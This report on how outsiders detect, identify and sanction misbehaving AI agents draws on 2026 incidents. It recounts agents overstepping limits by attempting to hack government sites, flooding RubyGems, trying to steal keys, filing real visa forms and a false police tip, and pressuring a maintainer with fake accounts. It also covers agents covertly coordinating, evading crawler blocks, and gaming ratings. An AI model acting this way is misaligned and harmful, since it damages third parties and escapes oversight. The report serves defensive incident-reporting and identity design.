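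Finding more sites was quick once people knew what to look for. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published posts to an AI agent and had it search for the odd names and stock phrases in them. Within hours, it found sites that the report hadn't mentioned. Volunteers later traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually couldn't tell which company's agents had written the posts.

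*OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) gives some examples. A high school teacher's chemistry wiki received nearly 30 edits between May and July. Agents swapped more than 100 messages about Iowa cancer statistics on simple text-sharing sites. They also requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times and left their queries in a log that anyone could read.

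One of the services involved was urlquery.net, a security tool that scans web addresses submitted by users and keeps public records of the scans. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents using the service to fetch data they couldn't get directly. Some of the submitted addresses contained a whole program. The evidence is weak for November 2025 and firmer from 6 March 2026, so the earliest of the firmer records had been public for more than six months when the researchers reported them on 23 September.

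Those records also show that agents that had only been looking up statistics tried three times to hack data providers, including an Australian government health website. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded. The day the findings came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Urlquery's scans are meant to show whether an address is dangerous, but in these records the scanned address often belonged to the victim.

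A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described similar requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, including failed attacks on the US Department of Education and Canada's national archives. The researchers found no case of agents reaching information that wasn't already public. On 1 October, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Asymmetric Security, a company that investigates computer intrusions, had needed only days to tie OpenAI agents to 55 targeted websites. That activity had begun in March.

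### The flood at RubyGems

The nearest thing to a gatekeeper catching the agents happened at RubyGems, the registry from which programmers download add-ons for the Ruby programming language. On 11 May 2026 a scanner belonging to the security company Mend flagged more than 120 malicious packages there. Within a day there were tens of thousands, from thousands of accounts, and RubyGems stopped accepting new users while it cleaned up. Mend's account, *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, calls these "attacker-controlled accounts" and treats the episode as an ordinary, if very large, attack. (Mend sells the scanner.)

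Four months passed before Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) tied the packages to OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They attribute hundreds of packages to its agents, but it's less clear who was behind the rest of the flood. Some agents tried to steal other users' access keys, and the researchers don't know whether any succeeded.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sums up the clues pointing to OpenAI. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, though this would be weak evidence alone, since anyone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could type those letters. The code also looked as if an AI model had written it. Finally, the packages fetched the same sort of files as the wiki agents and used similar tricks to do it. Willison finds this last clue the most convincing, because OpenAI had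 by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

RubyGems didn't need to know any of this to stop the flood, because a registry can suspend new sign-ups for a few days whether people or agents are abusing it. But the suspension also shut out every honest programmer who wanted an account that week, and it couldn't stop the same agents from operating elsewhere.

### Incidents that the testers reported

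In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported several unintended actions by its own models. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode, but only about five months after the earliest applications were filed.

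In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Marking the tip as spam kept it from wasting a detective's time but did not alert anyone to a problem at an AI company.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. The maintainer could refuse the code, and the service hosting the accounts could close them, but a stranger offering code with support from a few others looks much like normal open-source activity.

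A case from October shows how much can depend on one person paying attention. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises the accounts that both organisations published in November. Trajectory admitted to a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

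### Who raised the alarm

| What the agents did | Who is known to have noticed first | Time from the first known activity until the public knew whose agents they were |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days | 10 days |
| Posted on the German wiki | A moderator, after 9 days | 15 weeks |
| Flooded RubyGems | A security scanner, the same day | 4 months |
| Submitted visa forms | Anthropic | About 5 months |
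| Sent requests through urlquery.net | Outside researchers | More than 6 months |

As far as the published accounts show, no browser blocklist, search engine or network provider raised the alarm in any of these cases. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* credits independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had broken into, and government evaluators with exposing the recent incidents. A network provider may have warned a customer privately, and filters may have stopped some attacks that nobody wrote about. But a gatekeeper that understood what was happening at even one of these sites would have had good reason to say so.

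Their silence isn't very surprising. Safe Browsing looks for sites that endanger visitors, but in these incidents the danger came from the agents visiting the sites. Search engines copy public pages, so they could probably have reached some of the agents' messages. However, their spam filters look for pages designed to rank highly, and the wiki posts were meant to attract only other agents.

The delays are also long compared with those for other online crime. In Oest and colleagues' data, defenders took an average of about nine hours to detect a phishing attack. A system that takes four months to identify an agent's operator would be useless against an agent that tests stolen cards for an afternoon.

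These cases are a poor sample of misbehaving agents because they include only the ones that somebody found. Agents that kept quiet, worked alone or hid among a shop's ordinary customers would be missing. Most of the cases also come from one developer's test programmes.

### What outsiders can see

The request rate is the easiest signal to measure. Thirteen thousand edits in a week on a nearly dead wiki would stand out on any graph, as would tens of thousands of requests for one old news story. Rates are much less useful when agents spread their work around. Thirty edits in three months on the chemistry wiki would not exceed any sensible limit, and the hacking attempts that Cable and colleagues found took only a few requests each. A limit strict enough to catch such activity would also catch a teacher uploading a term's worth of notes.

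On the German wiki, network addresses were mainly useful for exposing the investigators. Visits from addresses linked to OpenAI showed that somebody at the company probably knew what was happening. The agents themselves used addresses from the cloud companies AWS and DigitalOcean, which have many other customers, and from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. When an agent works through a scanner or an archive, the target may see only that service's address. A government site that blocked Arquivo.pt to keep out the agents would lose its place in a public archive, and the agents would probably find another route. Signed requests could reveal which agent service sent a visitor, but only if that service takes part.

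A more basic weakness of browser traits, such as the lack of a screen, is that they can show only that a visitor is automated, which is also true of a harmless price-comparison agent. They may not reveal even automation. The agents on the German wiki had installed Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, so at least some of their visits could have come from a genuine browser.

These investigations relied mainly on repeated content. Wiedermann-Möller used it to get from one wiki to others in an afternoon, and researchers linked RubyGems to the wiki through the files that agents were after. Cable and colleagues drew similar links from shared targets, tactics and timing. The traffic they found on urlquery.net collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki, so the same agents were probably involved in both.

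The method only works, though, if investigators have a known example and can read the agent's text. An agent testing stolen cards leaves its text in the shop's payment records, which volunteers can't search. The agent also may not repeat itself. OpenAI's agents reused names and phrases so that other agents could find their messages, but a criminal can have a model write every message from scratch.

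Complaints depend on a victim knowing that something is wrong and whom to tell. The wiki's moderator saw spam, deleted it and had no reason to suspect an AI company. RubyGems saw an attack. Card networks can spot a pattern by combining many cardholders' disputes. Website owners have no comparable place to report an agent, and until they do, small incidents at different sites will continue to be handled separately.

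A site can also set up a honeypot, a decoy such as a hidden page or a fake password that an ordinary visitor has no reason to touch. Neely mentions one in the Epoch AI case. Touching the decoy is stronger evidence of intent than a high request rate, so there should be few false alarms. But a honeypot catches only agents that go snooping, not those that hoard a shop's stock.

### Why most alarms would be false

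Suppose a large network provider combines all these signals into one detector. The provider handles 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The detector catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, which would be impressive.

- Harmful sessions flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Harmless sessions flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alarms that are correct: 99 ÷ 10,099 ≈ 1%

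Ninety-nine of every hundred alarms are false, even though the detector is rarely wrong about any given session. Harmless sessions are so much more common than harmful ones that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the provider would need about 105 people working eight-hour days to check them all. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 100,000 harmless sessions.

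Safe Browsing can discard accidental matches by comparing full hashes, but there is no equivalent exact check for bad behaviour. A provider could add a second, slower check. If it caught 90% of harmful sessions and passed 99% of harmless ones, about 89 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both might flag an unusual but honest customer, such as a blind user whose agent does all the clicking.

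The detector's alarms are much more reliable when abuse is common. If 100,000 of the 10 million sessions were harmful, the same detector would raise 99,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be right. This helps explain why Mend's scanner flagged the RubyGems packages on the first day while other incidents went unnoticed for months. A gatekeeper watching from outside is likely to be much better at detecting mass abuse than at detecting the rare agent that does one terrible thing, which it is likely to handle badly.

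### What the developer's logs add

The company that runs an agent can log its instructions and steps, and often its written reasoning, so it doesn't have to guess from the traffic what the agent is doing. A shop sees a full basket and an abandoned checkout, whereas the log might show that somebody told the agent to keep the stock away from other buyers. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer it uses in its commercial products on records from the Hugging Face incident. It found that the reviewer, which had not been running during the test, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

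But a log only helps if somebody reads it and acts on it. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and traced the alert in June, but the tests continued. In early July, the leaders of incident response didn't realise that the agents were communicating with one another. After the break-in, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour. It also let outsiders in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent a total of six days at the company, a short time given the volume of records.

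A developer may also know about an agent's misbehavior and not report it. Von Arx and colleagues note that the final reports on Hugging Face, from late August, don't explicitly mention the German wiki, even though visits from OpenAI-linked addresses had begun in June. In the RubyGems case, Willison thinks OpenAI either still couldn't find the attack in its own logs or found it and chose not to tell the registry. Either possibility weakens the case for leaving detection to developers. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers behind both discoveries, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the wiki immediately.

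Anyone can download an open model and run an agent on their own computer, where the model's developer has no log of what it does. The only records belong to the operator, who may be the criminal. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. They argue that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting, because watching a few large companies misses too much.

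The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the most promising arrangement is for the affected company and the AI developer to share just enough information to connect their records. Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems, OpenAI knew what its agents had been doing, and a couple of matching credentials were enough to connect the two. The companies were lucky that OpenAI had found the relevant files and contacted Hugging Face.

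### A shared exchange for incident reports

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies that includes Nvidia, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike, wants to make this kind of exchange routine. On 4 August 2026 it published draft guidelines for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). In the draft, the alliance invites AI developers, companies that use agents, cloud providers and independent researchers to take part, with government agencies as observers.

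Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out what members would have to report. An incident counts if an AI system does any of the following:

- gets into or exploits somebody else's system without permission
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

Members would also report certain near misses. The agent's intentions make no difference, nor does its belief that it was in a simulation, which could otherwise have excused several of the 2026 incidents. Members would have to keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, and the permissions and credentials it used.

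The timetable has four parts:

1. Tell the affected organisations as soon as possible.
2. Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate.
4. Provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

If the deadlines for the Hugging Face break-in had been counted from 20 July, the confidential report would have been due on 24 July, the public one on 19 August and the update on 18 October. OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July, well before the public deadline, although it didn't publish its full technical report until 26 August. The rules would have mattered more for the German wiki. If the count had started when OpenAI-linked addresses first appeared there, SAFE would have had a report by 25 June, and the wiki's owner should have heard even sooner.

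However, it's debatable whether the wiki incident would have met the triggers for reporting. Anyone could edit the wiki, so a lawyer might argue that the agents needed no permission to post there, but they also tried to exploit weaknesses in the site, which strengthens the case for reporting. The false police tip would be even harder to fit under the triggers, since the tip website exists to receive tips from strangers. An agent that posts fake reviews or hoards a shop's stock would probably not meet them.

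SAFE also gives members no legal protection. A company that reports an incident promptly and in detail may be creating evidence for a lawsuit against itself, while a company that looks less hard for incidents has less to report. The alliance hopes that the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats will carry over. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but that was before anyone had to file a report.

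An Nvidia manager compared the scheme to NASA's reporting system for aviation safety, with the software around the agent serving as the flight recorder. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. This is slower than running a blocklist. A confidential report due next week would not help a shop under attack today, unless SAFE also shared the addresses, account names or phrases that would let other sites recognise the same agents.

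The alliance asked for public comments in August through a process hosted by the Linux Foundation, and SAFE still appears to be a draft. Governments have started making their own rules. After Anthropic's October report, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a way to report them. According to GovAI, California officials had said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

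## Tying conduct to an identity that can be sanctioned

A ban achieves little if the banned party can come back under another name, as the counterfeit sellers did with new domains. To punish an agent, a gatekeeper needs the agent to have an identity that stays the same between visits and is hard enough to replace that the operator would rather behave than start again. Most agents don't have such an identity by default.

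### Browser names and network addresses

A program that requests a web page normally sends a line of text, called the User-Agent, that names the program. Sites use this line to admit some crawlers and refuse others. But *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that anyone can copy another agent's name, since the program writes the line itself. Even an honest agent that runs on the Chromium browser may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly.

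A network address is harder to fake, because the site's reply has to reach it, but it often identifies the wrong company. If an agent's developer rents servers from a cloud provider, the provider may list their addresses as its own while the developer lists them as its agent's. Neither list does much to show which company sent a particular request. A developer can buy a block of addresses instead, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

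Agents could also give each site a secret password. This works for a few business partners, but not for an agent that might visit any site on the web, and every site that holds the password could leak it. Chan and colleagues note that a login token belongs to one service, so it can't show that the agent causing trouble at one shop is the same agent that caused trouble at another.

### Cloudflare's case against Perplexity

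On 4 August 2025, in a dispute over names and addresses, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, a company whose AI answers questions by reading the web, from its list of verified bots. This is the closest a gatekeeper has come so far to punishing an agent service.

Some of Cloudflare's customers found that Perplexity could still read their pages even after they had barred it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers by name. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how the company investigated. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all automated visitors in robots.txt and used its firewall to block the declared crawlers. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity described their contents in detail.

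Cloudflare reported that Perplexity's declared crawler made 20 to 25 million requests a day and that an undeclared crawler made another 3 to 6 million. The undeclared crawler presented itself as Chrome on a Mac, used addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched networks when sites blocked it. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped crawling when robots.txt disallowed it, and also when robots.txt allowed it but the site showed a block page.

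Cloudflare delisted Perplexity and added the undeclared crawler's characteristics to a rule that blocks AI crawlers. Even customers on the free plan can use this rule. When the block worked, Perplexity drew on other sites instead and gave less detailed answers.

Daring Fireball (2025) summarised Perplexity's reply to Cloudflare as an accusation of incompetence and publicity-seeking. Perplexity also accused Cloudflare of hiding its methods. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) contrasted AI assistants with older bots that indexed sites under rules set by site owners. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity didn't deny bypassing robots.txt, but argued that a site willing to show a page to a person should also show it to a bot acting for that person.

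Perplexity also disputed Cloudflare's numbers, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers for agents to use, for Perplexity's own (iTnews, *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*). Perplexity put its own use of BrowserBase at under 45,000 requests a day (PC Gamer, *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*), which would be at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare had attributed to it.

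Cloudflare's test is convincing on its central point, because the answers contained details that Perplexity could hardly have found anywhere else. It is much weaker on scale. Cloudflare said it had identified the undeclared crawler with machine learning and network signals, but it didn't publish enough for an outsider to check the count. Each test also began with a person's question, and Perplexity defends visits made to answer such questions. The test therefore can't show that Perplexity crawled sites unprompted.

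Cloudflare expected the crawler's behaviour to change as soon as it published its findings. Amazon later sued Perplexity, alleging that the company's shopping agent concealed what it was.

Delisting could hurt Perplexity because it is a known company with customers and millions of declared requests a day to protect. It would not have affected an anonymous operator running the same crawler, because that operator would not have been on the list.

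### How a signed request works

The two companies disagreed about whose requests were in dispute. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would let an agent service sign its requests so that any site can check where they came from. The draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a February 2024 standard for signing chosen parts of a web request.

The method uses a pair of matching keys. The service keeps the private key secret and makes signatures with it. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one. A visit to a shop goes like this:

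1. The agent service publishes its public key in a file at a standard location on its own domain.
2. The agent prepares its request and lists the parts that the signature will cover. It also adds the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The agent signs these details with the private key and sends the request.
4. The shop reads the service's address from the request and fetches the key file. It can keep a copy for later visits. A content delivery network can do this on the shop's behalf.
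5. The shop checks the signature against the public key.
6. If the signature is valid, the shop records the address of the key file as the agent's identity. It can then admit, slow down or block that identity.

A signed request for a page about shoes might look like this, with the address, key and signature shortened:

```
GET /shoes/red-trainers HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="agent.example"
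Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796464800; expires=1796465100;
    keyid="ba3e..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:k7Qx...:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request. The third shows where the shop can find the key. The next part lists what the signature covers: the type of request, the shop's domain, the page and the agent's address. The two long numbers are times in seconds, 300 apart, so this signature is valid for five minutes. The last line is the signature.

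A service's identity is the address of its key file, not the key itself, so the service can replace its key and every site it visits can still recognize it.

Meunier and Major also address the case where an agent works through another company's browser, which was central to Perplexity's complaint. The agent signs its request, and the browser company adds a second signature that covers the first. If Perplexity and BrowserBase had both signed this way, Cloudflare could have counted Perplexity's requests instead of inferring them.

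Web Bot Auth is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, took it up on 1 September 2026, and the current version expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it. ChatGPT's agent was already signing requests in August 2025, according to Cloudflare, and Visa's scheme for shopping agents also relies on signatures. Programmers have written request-signing software in several languages, and add-ons that let two common types of web server check the signatures. But Meunier and Major acknowledge that most web requests carry no signature.

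A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a public "card" on which a service would state its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. A shop could compare an agent's behaviour with its card, although the service fills in the card itself.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at a particular address, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised what it is doing. A criminal testing stolen cards could register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly.

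The signature may also cover less of a request than a shop would like, because the only part it must cover under the draft is the site's address. Anyone who intercepts a signature that covers only the address can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. An agent can prevent most of this by having the signature also cover the page and the type of request, as in the example. Even then, the signature doesn't cover the contents of a form, such as a card number or a product review, unless the agent also signs a fingerprint of them.

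If a thief steals the private key, the service can only remove the matching public key from its file. Sites that have stored a copy of the file will keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh it.

Web Bot Auth also doesn't meet all of a gatekeeper's needs. It gives sites no way to warn each other about an agent, and it doesn't stop a service from abandoning an address with a bad reputation and setting up a new one. Meunier and Major say they designed it for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. They also warn sites against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, because an unsigned visitor could be a person, an old program or an agent that nobody has updated.

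Even so, a verified address would be useful on a shared blocklist. Two shops that had trouble with the same service would both have recorded that address, whereas the network addresses they recorded would rarely match. The record would be reliable evidence against the service, since nobody else could have signed the requests without its key. It wouldn't identify the user, so a shop could block only the whole service.

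### Identifiers for individual agents

Chan and colleagues propose a more specific identifier for each user's instance of an agent. At a minimum it would be a unique number, protected by cryptography so that another agent couldn't copy it. It could also carry information such as a description of the underlying system.

An identifier like this would let a shop block one user's agent without blocking the others. It would also let investigators connect an agent's actions across several sites and trace sub-agents to the agent that created them, both of which were problems in the 2026 incidents. Without the identifier, an agent that splits a harmful job among ten sub-agents would look like ten harmless visitors.

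Nobody can tell from the number alone who should answer for the agent. Chan and colleagues therefore propose "identity binding", in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to the agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without displaying the owner's name. Besides the user, the link could also lead to an employer, or to an insurer that has agreed to cover the agent's mistakes.

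Their third proposal is certification. An auditor might certify which tools an agent can use, for example, or how much it may do without asking a person. A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because dishonest sites had more to gain from a seal.

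An ordinary shop would find it difficult to require identifiers, because conventional programs don't have them and the shop can't always tell such a program from an agent. Identifiers also give attackers a new target. Someone who learns which sites a wealthy user's agent visits could plant instructions there, and someone who steals an identifier could misbehave under it and leave its owner to take the blame.

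### The price of a new identity

Suppose that sites can recognise an agent reliably and refuse to deal with it after it cheats. Whether this deters cheating depends on money. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that earns fees from customers who trust it with their business. It can stay honest, or it can steal what customers have entrusted to it and start again under a new identity. In simple form, cheating pays if

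G > L + C

where G is the extra money from cheating now, L is the future income that the agent loses along with its reputation, and C is the cost of a new identity.

In an example using Gatta and colleagues' baseline percentages, an agent handles $1,000 of customers' money a month and keeps 6%, or $60, as its fee. If it cheats, it can keep 70%, or $700, so G is $640. A new identity attracts only 1% as much business and earns 60 cents a month, so the agent loses $59.40 every month from then on. If the operator values each month's income at 10% less than the previous month's, perhaps because it may not stay in business, the lost income is worth nine times the monthly amount, so L is about $535.

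| | Cheap identity | Costly identity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money from cheating (G) | $640 | $640 |
| Future income lost (L) | $535 | $535 |
| Cost of a new identity (C) | $50 | $200 |
| Result of cheating | Gains $55 | Loses $95 |

The calculation assumes that the old identity's customers never return under the new one. If all of them returned after four months, L would fall to about $184, and even $200 would be too little for an identity, which would have to cost about $456. A registration fee therefore does little by itself if a newcomer can quickly earn a good reputation or can buy one.

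A better reputation can also make an agent more dangerous, because customers trust it with more money. If the agent in the example handled $2,000 a month, G would be $1,280 and L about $1,075. Cheating would then earn the operator about $5 more than honesty, even with the $200 identity that was enough to keep the agent honest when it had half as much business. If the operator cared more about future income or earned a higher fee, a growing business would instead make it more careful.

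One remedy is a deposit that grows with the agent's business and that the agent loses if it cheats. With a 10% deposit, the agent handling $2,000 would gain $200 less from cheating, and even the $50 identity would be enough to deter it. But honest agents have to lock up the same money, and Gatta and colleagues find that larger deposits reduce the effort an honest agent puts into good service.

The paper also finds that cheating generally benefits an agent in fewer situations when it has to restart from nothing than when it keeps part of its old reputation. A gatekeeper that can link misconduct to an identity and exclude that identity therefore has a stronger deterrent than one that only lowers the identity's score.

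This is theory, and Gatta and colleagues chose the percentages for illustration, but it helps explain the cases so far. Perplexity had a large L because it had customers and access to websites to lose. An agent that tests stolen cards has no reputation to lose, so L is zero and only C matters. C could be as little as the price of a domain for an agent that signs its requests, and it is close to zero for one that doesn't sign and uses a rented address.

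A shop could make a ban more serious by letting unknown agents read its pages but not use the checkout until they had built up a track record. A banned agent would then lose a record that takes time to replace. Every honest newcomer would also have to wait, and established agent services would probably welcome that delay for future competitors.

### What happened when reputations were cheap

A large experiment with agent identities that cost almost nothing is already under way. ERC-8004, which launched on Ethereum in January 2026, is a standard for listing agents on blockchains, which are public records that no single company controls. Each agent gets a lasting identifier and can link it to a description of its services, and other users can leave ratings. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026.

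*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 agent registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May. Most of these registrations are probably not for working agents, since only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

The ratings were worse. The registry's only rule against self-promotion bars an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it, and an owner can get round this by opening another wallet. A reviewer doesn't have to show that it ever dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

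The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this trick, but averages could still be manipulated because most agents have only a few ratings. One more perfect score would raise the typical agent above 90, the threshold for trust that Xiong and colleagues used.

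| Blockchain | Typical cost of moving a score past 90 | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $0.055 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | $0.0042 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | $0.0027 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The costs are easy to verify because they are the fees for recording one rating. The flags are less certain because Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same original source of money, which might also catch strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange. The largest groups did behave suspiciously, though, working through long lists of agents and giving them the same scores and labels.

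Little money depended on these ratings. The median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments, although that was 259 times the cost of changing its score. Fraudsters would have more reason to manipulate the ratings of more valuable agents.

ERC-8004 identifiers are permanent and public, but they are useless for punishment. According to Gatta and colleagues, an agent that cheats can register again for a small fee and then restore its reputation for a few cents. If a gatekeeper blocked agents based on these ratings, a competitor could use the same weakness to ruin an honest agent's score and get it banned for a quarter of a cent.

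Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real payment or task, using the median rating instead of the average, and limiting the influence of any one reviewer or group funded by the same source. They would also make a score more expensive to change when more money depends on it. Card networks already have something like the first safeguard, because a customer can't dispute a payment that never happened.

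### Accountability without a public name

Requiring a verified legal name would make identities hard to replace, since few people can get a second one, but it would also let sites track users. An agent acts on its user's behalf all day, so if every site could see the same identifier, sites could combine their records and learn which doctor the user had consulted, which jobs the user had applied for and what the user had read about divorce.

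Chan and colleagues also warn that hackers could steal the identity records, and that less anonymity could expose people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and discourage unpopular ideas. They conclude that some uses of agents shouldn't require identity binding. Meunier and Major have a similar concern about signed requests and recommend that a key represent a company or a role instead of a person. This protects users, but it also means that a signature can't identify an abusive user.

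One compromise is for a trusted intermediary to hold the user's identity and reveal it only under agreed conditions, as internet providers do when they identify a customer for a criminal investigation. A developer could do the same for its own users. It could give each user a different code for every shop and include that code in the signed part of the request, so that shops couldn't match users by comparing codes. A shop could ban a code, and the developer would stop the user from returning with another. This depends on the developer enforcing bans against its own paying customers, and it still leaves one company with a complete record of who did what.

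Chan and colleagues also mention proof that a real person is responsible for an agent, without revealing which person. A bank or government office could check each person's identity once and issue them a single digital credential. The user's agent would then give each site a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, along with a code that stays the same at that site but differs at every other site. The site would learn only that the user is a real person who isn't already banned there. A replacement identity would be hard to get because the issuer wouldn't give anyone a second credential.

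Criminals could still steal or rent other people's credentials, but that would cost more than a new wallet or domain. The bigger drawback for gatekeepers is that they can't share a blocklist, because each site sees a different code for the same person. Someone banned from one shop for testing stolen cards could move to the next with a clean record. To stop that, the issuer would need a way to cancel the credential everywhere, and a mistaken cancellation could then lock an innocent person's agent out of every site that requires a credential.

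## Choosing the sanction and the party it falls on

A shop that can trace a bad request to a signed address still has to decide what to block. It could end that one visit, which may not stop the harm, or refuse the entire agent service, which also turns away honest customers.

### Six possible targets

| Target | What a block stops | Innocent people affected | How an offender gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
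| One session | The current visit | Almost none | Starts another session |
| The user's account | Later sessions from that account | The user, if someone hijacked the agent | Opens or buys another account |
| The operator | All the agents that a person or company runs | Customers and staff who rely on the operator's other agents | Uses a new name, unless someone checks identities |
| The signing key | Every request signed with that key | All the service's users, until it publishes a new key | Publishes a new key at the same address |
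| The agent product | Every user's sessions | All its honest users | Moves to another product |
| The developer | All the developer's products | Users of every product, including harmless ones | Hard for a known company; easy for an anonymous one |

When a private shopper uses an agent, blocking the account usually has the same effect as blocking the operator. The effects differ when one company runs hundreds of agents from many accounts. Blocking a key is mainly useful after someone has stolen it.

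The right target depends on why the agent misbehaved. If a criminal told it to test stolen cards, the gatekeeper should sanction that operator, who could repeat the abuse in a new session if only the current one were ended. If instructions planted in a review hijacked the agent, ending the session stops the immediate harm, but only the developer can make the product more resistant. If the agent chose a harmful method by itself, every user's agent may have the same fault, so restricting the whole product can be fair.

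A signature identifies only the service, so a shop needs the developer's help to block one user. The threat of a block on the whole service gives the developer a reason to help. Card networks similarly get banks to drop bad merchants by holding the banks responsible.

### Deterrence and containment

A sanction can work by deterrence, which requires a person or company that will behave better to avoid the penalty. It can also work by containment, which limits what an agent can do even if the agent doesn't know it is being punished.

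Kolt explains why the usual ways of enforcing duties on human agents work poorly on AI agents. An employer can dismiss a dishonest employee, a court can impose a fine or a prison sentence, and other people can stop trusting the employee. Dismissing an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and difficult if the agent can resist being shut down. Fines, prison and a loss of trust don't deter software that places no value on money, freedom or reputation.

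Programming agents to care about money or freedom could make matters worse. An agent that wanted its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Kolt also points out that harm often comes from incompetence rather than bad motives, and a penalty won't help an agent understand an unfamiliar refund policy.

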